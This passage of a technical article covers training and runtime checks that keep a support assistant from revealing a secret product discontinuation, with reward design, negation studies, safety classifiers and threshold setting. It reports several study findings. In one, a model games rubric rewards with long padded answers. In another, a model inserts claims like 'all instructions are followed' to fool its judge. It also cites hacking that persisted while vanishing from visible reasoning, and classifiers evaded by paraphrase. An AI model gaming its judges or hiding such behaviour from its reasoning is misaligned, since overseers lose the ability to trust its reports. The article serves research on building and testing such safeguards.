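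In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the all-or-nothing reward in an open training recipe from Amazon. They avoided most of its drawback by keeping the lists of conditions short. Their single requests had two to six conditions, and their longer conversations averaged 2.7. A model that meets each condition 80% of the time meets all the conditions in a list of three in 51% of attempts. They also dropped prompts that the model already passed more than 80% of the time, and those that a teacher model failed in all four attempts. During this stage, the model's score on *AdvancedIF* rose from 45.5% to 62.9%. They did not try a fractional reward, so the result is evidence that the all-or-nothing reward works, but not that it works better than a fractional one.

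Chang and colleagues also had to control what went on the list, because when they added desirable but optional conditions, for about ten per prompt, the model started writing long, repetitive answers to cover as many as possible. They limited the number of conversations in which the right response was to decline, so that the model would not learn to refuse too often. A printer maker would face the same risk, because "I can't discuss that" satisfies almost any prohibition. If the answer must also do the task, the model can't earn a reward by refusing everything.

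### When easy conditions pay for a broken one

Basing a reward on the sum of separate conditions invites reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developers wanted. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* documents this in medical advice. A small model trained on a weighted sum of conditions learned to satisfy the easy ones. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both conditions that physicians had written for the case. One was that the advice to seek care must not be buried in text.

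The researchers predicted this by editing the untrained model's answers and rescoring them. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the conditions into two to five groups. A group counts only if the answer meets all of its conditions and doesn't trigger a "failure clause", such as delaying urgent care. In the table below, coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written conditions that the researchers kept out of training. A language model assigned both scores.

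| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same conditions, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the conditions without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. Giving partial credit within each group (36.3) and giving a single overall score both worked about as well as requiring every condition. The results are therefore stronger evidence against adding up separate conditions than for an all-or-nothing rule. None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to its starting level. Fine-tuning the model on example answers, without any reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3, though the model got worse at science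 questions.

ProRubric still adds up its groups, so an answer that reveals the Model K news could earn credit from the others. A printer maker could use the important conditions as a gate instead:

reward = task done × prohibition kept × fraction of the style rules met

An answer that leaked would then score 0, however polite it was. If the model met each condition 80% of the time, its average reward would be 0.51, and far fewer groups would contain only answers that scored 0. None of these papers tests this exact reward, but it avoids both the problem of rare rewards and the problem of politeness making up for a leak.

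### Assigning the blame to particular tokens

A single reward for the whole answer doesn't show which words broke the rule. If the assistant correctly explains how to clean the print head and then adds that the Model K is being discontinued, the penalty also applies to the cleaning instructions. *Rubrics to Tokens* addresses this by training a second model to estimate how relevant each token is to each condition. A language model produced the examples of violations, either by minimally rewriting good answers to break a condition or by generating answers without being told about the condition.

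Each token's reward is its relevance if the answer meets the condition, or minus its relevance if it doesn't. The software then subtracts the answer's average token reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a violating answer has ten tokens. Two reveal the news and have a relevance of 0.9 each, and the other eight have a relevance of 0.1 each. The average reward is −0.26 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the two revealing tokens get −2.0 each and the others get +0.5 each. Training adds half of each value to the advantage for the whole answer.

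This raised the share of answers that met every condition by an average of 2.5 points over the better of the two ordinary rewards, and used 8.5% more computing time. In one example, the answer was supposed to attribute recent global warming to human emissions but attributed it to the sun instead. The relevance model highlighted the sentence with the wrong claim, so it can locate a violation of meaning as well as a forbidden word.

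The relevance model helps less when the language model obeys a prohibition. In an answer that correctly left out a forbidden word, every token had a relevance near zero, since no particular token made the answer comply. The language model still has to learn what to write instead from the reward for the whole answer. That reward also has to come from a judge that recognises the violation, because the relevance model only distributes the judge's verdict across the tokens.

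### What training learns from a word check

Chang and colleagues check forbidden words with code, which is appropriate if the rule is about words. If the rule prohibits a meaning, a word check can make training reward what the rule forbids. For example, if a customer asks whether the Model K is being discontinued, and the reward requires an answer that avoids the stem "discontinu-", training can reward a reply that reveals the discontinuation in other words.

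| Answer | Answers the question? | Avoids the stem? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it will be discontinued." | Yes | No | 0 |
| "Production ends in June." | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| "No, it will stay on sale." | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| "I can't discuss whether it will be discontinued." | No | No | 0 |

Training on this reward would teach the assistant to paraphrase the secret or lie about it, and never to give the permitted refusal. A token filter at least leaves the model unchanged.

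The printer maker has to change both conditions. The prohibition condition must check whether the answer's meaning breaks the rule, using a tool such as a model that reads the policy or one of the faster constraint scorers. The task condition must accept a refusal that tells the customer whom to ask, because otherwise no honest answer can earn the reward.

Even a good judge makes mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them during training. The model that He and colleagues trained started adding phrases to its answers that could mislead the judge, such as "all instructions are followed". They trained a better judge on human verdicts and added a condition against such self-praise, which solved that problem. The better judge still agreed with people only moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.73, up from 0.52 before training. If a judge for the printer rule regularly missed hints about spare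 parts, the assistant could learn to give such hints.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

### Training on text that says "not"

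*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong reason not to replace the reward with fine-tuning on documents that include sample leaks labelled "Never write this". The researchers invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They generated documents that presented each claim as true, then added warnings before and after the text saying that the claim was false.

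Before training, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, expressed belief in the claims 2.5% of the time. This rose to 88.6% after training on the documents with warnings, compared with 92.4% after training on the documents without warnings. When the researchers instead put the documents with warnings in the prompt, the rate was 15.3%. So the model could understand the warnings when it read them in the prompt, but training on the same documents still taught it the claims.

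Putting the negation inside the claim worked much better. After training on documents with sentences like "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief fell to 0% for one of the two claims tested and to 7% for the other, which was that an invented man worked as a dentist. The trained model denied this second claim when asked openly, but often wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. Belief in it fell to 1.6% when the researchers stopped training the model to predict words related to dentistry.

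The problem can extend to behaviour. After training on conversations labelled as examples of what not to do, one smaller model misbehaved about as often as it did after training on the same conversations without the labels. This did not happen with every model. The experiments don't show that conjunctive supervision has the same flaw, because they trained models to predict the unwanted text, whereas a reward can penalise a violation without teaching the model to reproduce it.

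The printer maker should therefore train on good answers rather than on leaks labeled as wrong, and it should use invented products in its examples. Training on the real announcement could store the secret in the model, which could then reveal it even after the internal notice was removed from the prompt.

### An objective for negated questions

Models also struggle with negation in questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models ordinary questions and negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

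Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it. Rana similarly found that instructions fail more often under high semantic pressure. Inside the models, the negation reduced support for the original answer and increased support for another of the same kind, such as a different city. The same changes occurred in the failures but were too weak to prevent repetition.

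Yoon and colleagues' training objective, ALiT, strengthens these changes in proportion to the model's confidence. It starts from the model's logits:

target logits = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

In an invented example, "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6 for the ordinary question, and the negation changes these to 8 and 7, so the model still answers "Madrid". If the developer wants another answer to lead "Madrid" by at least 2, half of the original gap, the smallest β that works is 2. This doubles the changes caused by the negation, giving "Madrid" 6 and "Paris" 8. Training then moves the model's probabilities for the negated question towards the ones these logits produce, while a second term in the loss discourages changes to its answers to ordinary questions.

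The table compares this objective with others on Gemma 3 12B. Unlikelihood training directly lowers the probability of the unwanted answer. DPO is a form of preference alignment. Variety is higher when the model relies less on its most common replacement.

| Training | Changed the answer | Replacement of the right kind | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 86.5% |
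| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 75.2% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 96.8% | 100% | 8.0% |
| DPO | 100% | 42.8% | 73.6% |

Much of ALiT's improvement carried over to five sets of questions from other sources, where the share of changed answers rose from 47% to 85%. ALiT hardly affected the model's general abilities.

ALiT is still a poor fit for the printer rule. If the rule suppresses "yes" as an answer to "Will the Model K be discontinued?", the natural replacement of the same kind is "no", which is a lie. Ordinary fine-tuning's low variety counts against it here, but would be harmless for the printer maker, which wants the same refusal every time. The more useful idea is to correct the model more strongly where it is more confident. Training examples for a prohibition should include direct questions with the secret in the prompt, because the model is most likely to disclose it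 there.

### Training compared with a check during decoding

Anthropic's test of its Constitutional Classifiers comes closest to a direct comparison. The classifiers blocked far more jailbreak attempts than the model's own safety training did. Those attempts came from people or programs trying to break the rules, so the test probably understates how well training works with ordinary customers. The rest of the table below comes from separate experiments.

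| | Training | Check during decoding |
|---|---|---|
| New rule at run time | More training, unless the model has learned to follow rules in its prompt | Immediate, if the check reads the rule as text |
| Cost per output | None | A few percent more time for a probe, or seconds for a policy-reading model |
| Visibility of failures | A violation looks like any other answer | Each answer has a score, but missed violations still pass unnoticed |
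| Unfamiliar wordings | May carry over, but hard to predict | Depends on the scorer, and also hard to predict |

A rule may also need to be lifted. Once the printer maker announces that it is discontinuing the Model K, it can delete the rule from a check the same day, but a model trained to keep that particular secret may still refuse to discuss it.

Training avoids the need to check each output, but this favours training only if there are enough outputs. The instruction-following stage of *Rufus-Air* ran for 90 steps, with 256 prompts per step and 16 answers to each, so software had to generate and judge about 369,000 answers. A support assistant that gives 1,000 answers a day would need about a year to reach that many checks. Training for a single rule should need fewer answers, but the printer rule may last only a few months.

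A stronger reason to have a check is that its scores show the operator which questions bring the assistant close to a violation. The check can also stop an answer before the customer reads it. With training alone, the operator learns of a leak only when someone happens to read the transcript.

Neither approach is dependable on new wordings. After ALiT training, the model still gave its original answer to 15% of negated questions from other sources, compared with 3% from the source it had trained on. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained embedding models on one kind of negation, but the models did not improve on another. A check is at least easier to correct, because the operator can add an example to a policy-reading model's prompt without changing the assistant.

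### Using both

Training is best suited to teaching a model to obey prohibitions in general, while a check is best suited to enforcing a particular rule. The printer maker, or more likely its model supplier, could train the model on many invented prohibitions, placing each in the system prompt and rewarding only answers that are both useful and compliant. *Rufus-Air* already trains this way in some of its conversations, where users challenge the system prompt's rules. The printer maker then adds the Model K rule to the prompt and the check, and can remove it from both when it expires.

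A better-trained model also makes the check more effective. In the earlier redrawing example, training that lowered the share of violating drafts from 95% to 10% would cut the share of customers who receive a violation from 49% to 0.6%.

This calculation assumes that the check catches the same share of violations after training, which won't be true if the same judge supplied the reward. Suppose that half of the untrained model's answers break the rule, and that the judge always misses one kind of violation, which makes up 5% of violations. If training removes exactly the answers that the judge rejects, 4.8% of the remaining answers are violations, and the same judge would catch none of them when used as the check. A different judge that caught 95% of them would reduce violations to about 0.25% of answers. The printer maker should therefore use one judge for training and another, with different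 weaknesses, for the check.

The check can also supply new training examples. When it blocks a draft and a person confirms that the draft broke the rule, the developer can pair that draft with the approved refusal for preference alignment. Drafts that the check blocked wrongly are just as useful, because the developer can use them as chosen answers to teach the model what it may still say about the Model K.

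## Testing the check and setting its threshold

The printer maker needs to know how often a check is wrong, and on what kinds of text, before relying on it. A check that matches words and one that responds to meaning can score equally well on obvious violations. They differ on reworded violations and on harmless text that resembles a violation, so the test set needs plenty of both.

### A test set for one rule

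The table gives an example of each type of text to include for the repaired printer rule, which forbids stating, implying or denying that the Model K will be discontinued.

| Type | Example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | "The Model K printer will be discontinued." | violation |
| Paraphrase | "Production of the Model K ends in June." | violation |
| Hint | "Model K owners may want to stock up on spare parts." | violation |
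| Denial | "The Model K is staying on sale." | violation |
| Denial about another product | "The Model J will not be discontinued." | allowed |
| Mention | "I can't discuss whether the Model K will be discontinued." | allowed |
| Translation | "Das Modell K wird eingestellt." | violation |
| Same topic | "The Model K prints on both sides of the page." | allowed |

The German verb can mean either "discontinued" or "adjusted", so the check may need the customer's question to determine which applies. Translated denials and mentions belong in the test set too, because good results in English may not carry over. Jung, So and colleagues (*Thunder-KoNUBench*) tested 47 language models in Korean and found that they did worse when a sentence contained a negation. Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (*Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*) built entailment tests in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian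 from pairs of examples that differ in negation, a format the printer maker could copy.

Pairs are useful in English as well. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) describes the benchmark CondaQA, which takes a passage containing a negation and adds three edited versions: a paraphrase, one that changes what the negation applies to, and one without the negation. The printer maker could pair "Production of the Model K ends in June" with "I can't say whether production of the Model K ends in June", and count the pair as correct only if the check classifies both sentences correctly. A check that flags everything about the Model K's future would get half of these sentences right but none of the pairs.

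*FlexGuard* (2026) criticises existing moderation benchmarks for giving each text one fixed label, which makes them unsuitable for testing stricter or looser enforcement. The printer maker can avoid this problem by labelling each item under the repaired rule and under the literal, secrecy and no-commitments readings. It can then reuse the test set if it later changes its mind about denials. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) similarly analyses surface wording separately from harmful aims and neutral reporting.

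### What a "not" applies to

A sentence can contain "not" and still reveal the news. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) tests whether models can distinguish such sentences from full negations. Each of its 1,261 test items gives a sentence and four altered versions, and the model has to pick the one that negates the whole sentence. One item starts from the statement that chromosome 2 is the second-largest human chromosome and spans more than 242 million base pairs. The last column applies the same changes to "The Model K, which prints in colour, will be discontinued."

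| Version | Chromosome 2 | Printer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard negation | It isn't the second-largest. | "The Model K, which prints in colour, will not be discontinued." |
| Local negation | It is the second-largest but doesn't span that many base pairs. | "The Model K, which does not print in colour, will be discontinued." |
| Contradiction | It is the smallest. | "The Model K, which prints in colour, will stay on sale." |
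| Paraphrase | It is the second-biggest. | "The Model K, a colour printer, is being phased out." |

The literal reading allows denials, but under it the local negation and the paraphrase are violations. A check that treats "not" as the sign of a denial would pass the local negation and might block the contradiction. The repaired rule forbids all four, but a check that uses negatives to recognise refusals can still mistake a violation for a refusal, as in "I can't help with the print head, but the Model K will be discontinued."

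With step-by-step instructions and no examples, GPT-4.1 chose the wrong answer on 6.4% of items and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 8.5%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, was wrong on 48.6%, while guessing would be wrong on 75%. Local negations accounted for 71% to 92% of each model's mistakes, and GPT-4.1 never chose the paraphrase. The larger models seldom mistook a rewording for a reversal, but they sometimes misjudged what a "not" applied to. Current models are stronger and probably make fewer of these mistakes.

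So and colleagues wrote the standard and local negations by hand, because language models often negated only part of a sentence when asked to negate all of it. A printer maker that generates test items with a language model should expect similar errors and have someone read every item.

### Holding out whole types of rewording

If the test paraphrases match the types of examples used to build the check, a good score may only mean that the check has learned those types. The printer maker should therefore list the ways an answer could reword the news, such as synonyms, the style of a formal notice, slang, replies that depend on the question ("Yes, in June") and contrasts with other products ("The Model J and the Model L are staying"). It should keep some of these types out of the training data, the prompt and the choice of threshold, and use them only in the final test.

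In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open safety classifiers on responses and their paraphrases, and counted how often at least one paraphrase of a response changed the verdict. They then trained the classifiers to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores, and tested them on styles not included in the training: Shakespearean, legal, overdramatic and pirate. The table covers responses that the classifier had confidently rated safe in their original wording.

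| Classifier | Ordinary paraphrases | New styles | New styles, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.3% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.8% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.1% | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.8% | 49.4% | 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.6% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.5% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

A developer who tested only ordinary paraphrases would have concluded that these classifiers almost never flag a safe response because of its wording. After the training, all six classifiers changed their verdicts less often on clearly unsafe responses in the new styles. On safe responses, the training helped three classifiers and made the other three worse.

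Before training, between 36% and 75% of the responses that a classifier confidently rated unsafe had at least one ordinary paraphrase that it rated safe. These figures are weak evidence, partly because several are round numbers such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that few responses fell into this group. The language model that judged whether sentences matched in meaning was also unreliable. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning by human ratings. In one published example, the classifier's safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90 when "Don't let anyone in" is paraphrased as "Prevent any unauthorized access". These sentences don't mean the same thing, so a different score may be correct.

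One classifier gave two harmless refusals different safety scores: 0.98 for "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 for "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations". A printer check could make the same kind of mistake with mentions, so the test set should include refusals in many wordings.

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 more recent systems, both specialised classifiers and general-purpose models. They had a language model paraphrase all the machine-written samples in their tests of harmful content, so that systems could not recognise the samples by the original model's style. The best systems of both kinds caught 93% to 96% of harmful content. This is encouraging, but they do not compare results before and after paraphrasing, so we can't tell how many violations the systems missed because of the rewording. They also left borderline cases out of the set of user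 requests, although a prohibition check has to deal with many such cases.

They chose a paraphrasing model that was not among the systems under test, and the printer maker should do the same. Their paraphraser sometimes changed the meaning, usually by removing hedges. Removing the hedge from "The Model K may be discontinued" would turn it into a direct statement and put it under the wrong type.

### People's labels and their disagreements

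At least three people should label each item separately. They need the written rule and the customer's question, but should not know which type of text the writer intended. The labellers will learn the secret from the test set, so the printer maker should either choose employees who already know it or replace the Model K with an invented printer.

The percentage of items on which two people agree can be misleading when violations are uncommon. Suppose each person marks 10% of the items as violations, and they agree on 90% of all items. If they had marked items at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 82%, because both would usually choose "allowed". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

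kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The printer maker should report agreement for each type of text, because near-perfect agreement on direct violations can hide disagreement about hints. It should also give the check's results with and without the disputed items.

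In *Thunder-NUBench*, a second author checked each item, and the team discussed disagreements at regular meetings, updated its guidelines and revised earlier items to match. The printer maker could revise its rule the same way. If people keep disagreeing about spare-parts advice, the rule needs another sentence. The printer maker should still report how often people disagreed before the discussion, because that rate is the best indication of how clear the rule was.

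### Testing several wordings of the rule

A policy-reading model takes the rule as text, so its verdicts may depend on how the rule is worded. In *Thunder-NUBench*, GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 6.4% to 11.9% when a short definition of the task replaced the step-by-step instructions.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, using a simple rule about length and a fixed program to check it. Nine models did 100 short writing tasks, three times for each wording of the rule.

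| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

The third instruction is positive and did almost as badly as the fourth, so negative wording alone does not explain the poor results. In a separate test that required a strict data format, an "avoid" wording did better than the positive one (20.6% against 13.1%). The wording also changed how the models ranked. Under "Use no word count except N", 24% of the pairs of models that had a clear order swapped places, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first of eleven to fifth.

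The models complied 12 percentage points less often with "Your answer should have no length other than N words" than with "Answer using exactly N words", although five people all judged that the two instructions required the same length. Unclear instructions alone therefore don't explain the models' difficulty.

Zhan and colleagues tested models that had to follow a rule, and the effect may be larger or smaller in models that judge whether others have followed one. The printer maker can measure it by writing its rule in four or five ways, asking the labellers to confirm that the versions mean the same thing, and running the test set with each. It should report the average and the worst result, as Zhan and colleagues recommend. If it wants to deploy the best wording, it should choose that wording on separate examples and save the test set for the final measurement.

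### What to report

The most important figure is recall, the share of violations that the check catches, and the printer maker should calculate it separately for each type of violation. Suppose a check catches 98% of direct violations and 55% of paraphrases. If four-fifths of the violations in the test set are direct, its overall recall is 89%, which hides the fact that it misses almost half of the paraphrases. If the check relies mostly on matching words, the gap between the two figures will usually show it.

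Over-blocking should also be measured separately for each kind of text. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic will be low for almost any check, because few customers ask about a printer's future. The false-alarm rates on mentions, denials about other products and harmless text about the Model K show whether the assistant can still do its job when customers do ask.

The results also need margins of error. If the check catches 95 of 100 paraphrases, the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes far more text. If a check raises no false alarms on n harmless sentences, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing that it is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 sentences without a false alarm. The printer maker can take these sentences from old support conversations, and people need to read only the ones that the check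 flags. *BELLS-O* uses 300 harmless samples in each of its two tests of harmful content, so even if a check raised no false alarms on one of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 1%.

Waibl and colleagues measure detection, false alarms, delay and cost together, because a high detection rate may be useless if each check takes three seconds. In their tests, the specialised classifiers had a median speed about five times that of the general-purpose models. For a check during decoding, the printer maker should report how many words of a violation the customer can read before the check acts, and how much longer the whole answer takes. It should give figures for the slowest 5% of answers as well as the median, since redrawing can make a few answers very slow.

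People should also read the answers that customers receive. For each question, they can compare the answers with the check on and off, without knowing which is which. They should note whether the assistant answered everything it was allowed to, refused unnecessarily, said anything false or wrote awkward sentences. A check can score well on every measure of detection even when the assistant gives false denials or refuses to explain how to clean a print head.

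### Grading with a different judge

The model that steers generation must not also be used to grade the results. If the software redraws until the check accepts an answer, the check will find no violations in the accepted answers, however many they contain. In the earlier redrawing example, 95% of drafts and 49% of accepted answers revealed the news, but the same check would give a violation rate of 0% for the accepted answers.

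The best graders are people, who should read a random sample of the answers that the check passed. If violations are rare overall, most of the sample should come from conversations about the Model K, where violations are likelier. A different model can grade larger numbers once people have measured its errors. If that model catches a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of compliant answers, then

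true violation rate = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

For example, if r is 90%, f is 2% and the model flags 3% of the answers, about 1.1% of the answers are violations. The printer maker should measure r on violations that got past the first check, because those may be harder for the second model to detect than typical ones.

### From error rates to a threshold

Suppose the assistant writes a million sentences, of which 0.1% are violations, and the check has 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 950 of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless sentences. Only 9% of its alarms are right. The general formula is

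share of alarms that are right = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of sentences that are violations, also called the base rate. A customer who gets a harmless 20-sentence answer has an 18% chance of an interruption, since 1 − 0.99^20 is 0.18. As with checks on every token, the real figure will be lower if false alarms cluster.

The next table shows, with invented error rates, what happens when the printer maker raises the threshold.

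| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Harmless 20-sentence answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 18% |
| Medium | 85% | 0.2% | 850 | 1,998 | 30% | 4% |
| High | 60% | 0.02% | 600 | 200 | 75% | 0.4% |

Developers can easily miss this problem if their test set contains many violations. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), an average of 95.5% of a detector's alarms were correct on two datasets where at least 82% of the items were true cases. On a dataset with only 10.5% true cases, 18.3% of its alarms were correct, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicted. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that if 2% of citations were fabricated, about 24 of every 25 citations that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. A more sensitive detector can also be the worse choice. *Fusion Under Component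 Failure* (2026) finds that if 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble of detectors that raised false alarms 9.4 times as often. It advises users to derive thresholds from their own base rate.

The printer maker won't know its base rate exactly, so it should report results for a range of plausible rates, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends. The paper also suggests checking only where the risk is high, which raises the base rate. If all 1,000 violations occur among 20,000 sentences from conversations about the Model K, and the maker runs the check only on those, the same error rates give 950 true alarms and 190 false ones, so 83% of the alarms are correct.

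That calculation is too optimistic, because harmless sentences about the Model K are harder to judge than other harmless sentences. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for a detector tested with attacks making up 2% of cases. When the other cases were ordinary, 11.7% of its alarms were right, but when they were all difficult, only 3.9% were. If the printer check's false-alarm rate on this topic is 5% instead of 1%, it raises 950 false alarms and only half of its alarms are right. Half is still far better than 9%, though the check will miss any violation in a conversation it doesn't read.

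#### What each mistake costs

The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm that leads to a redrawn sentence costs a short delay, while one that ends the answer may cost a customer's patience. If the violation score is a true probability, the expected cost is lowest when the software intervenes above

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed violation)

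If a leak is as bad as 50 unnecessary refusals, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

Scores are seldom true probabilities on real traffic, particularly if the developers fitted them on a set in which half the sentences were violations. Developers can correct such a score for a base rate of 0.1% by converting it to odds and multiplying by 0.001/0.999. A score of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1, which become about 0.019 to 1, a probability of 1.9% and just below the 2% threshold. The correction assumes that the mix of violations and the mix of harmless sentences are the same in real traffic as in the balanced set, so the printer maker should also count real alarms during a trial period.

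#### Checking the threshold again

A threshold can stop working when something else in the system changes. Probes are particularly at risk because updating the assistant's model changes the numbers they read. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures a probe's false-alarm rate on the same harmless texts before and after a model update, and counts the probe as damaged if the rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. A lower rate isn't necessarily an improvement, because the probe may now give lower scores to everything, including violations. The printer maker should therefore rerun the probe on its violations as well as on harmless texts.

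Changes to the prompt can also change the verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) defines a flip rate, which for output checks is the share of responses on which a safety classifier changes its verdict when retrieved documents are added to the prompt. The printer maker can run the same test by adding an irrelevant manual page to the conversation. It should not count correct changes, such as a different verdict on "Yes, in June" when the question is about a delivery date.

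### What theory rules out

*Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) and *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) give theoretical reasons why no efficient filter can catch forbidden meanings in every case. These are worst-case results, but an assistant that writes "Production of the Model K ends in June" is not hiding anything. Any customer can understand the sentence, so a capable model should be able to recognise it as a violation.

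Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often a check misses ordinary paraphrases like this one. The rate may be very different for a secret about a printer than for the harmful content in published tests, where the subject alone often reveals the violation. Hints are harder to judge, because people may disagree about whether a hint breaks the rule even with the rule in front of them.
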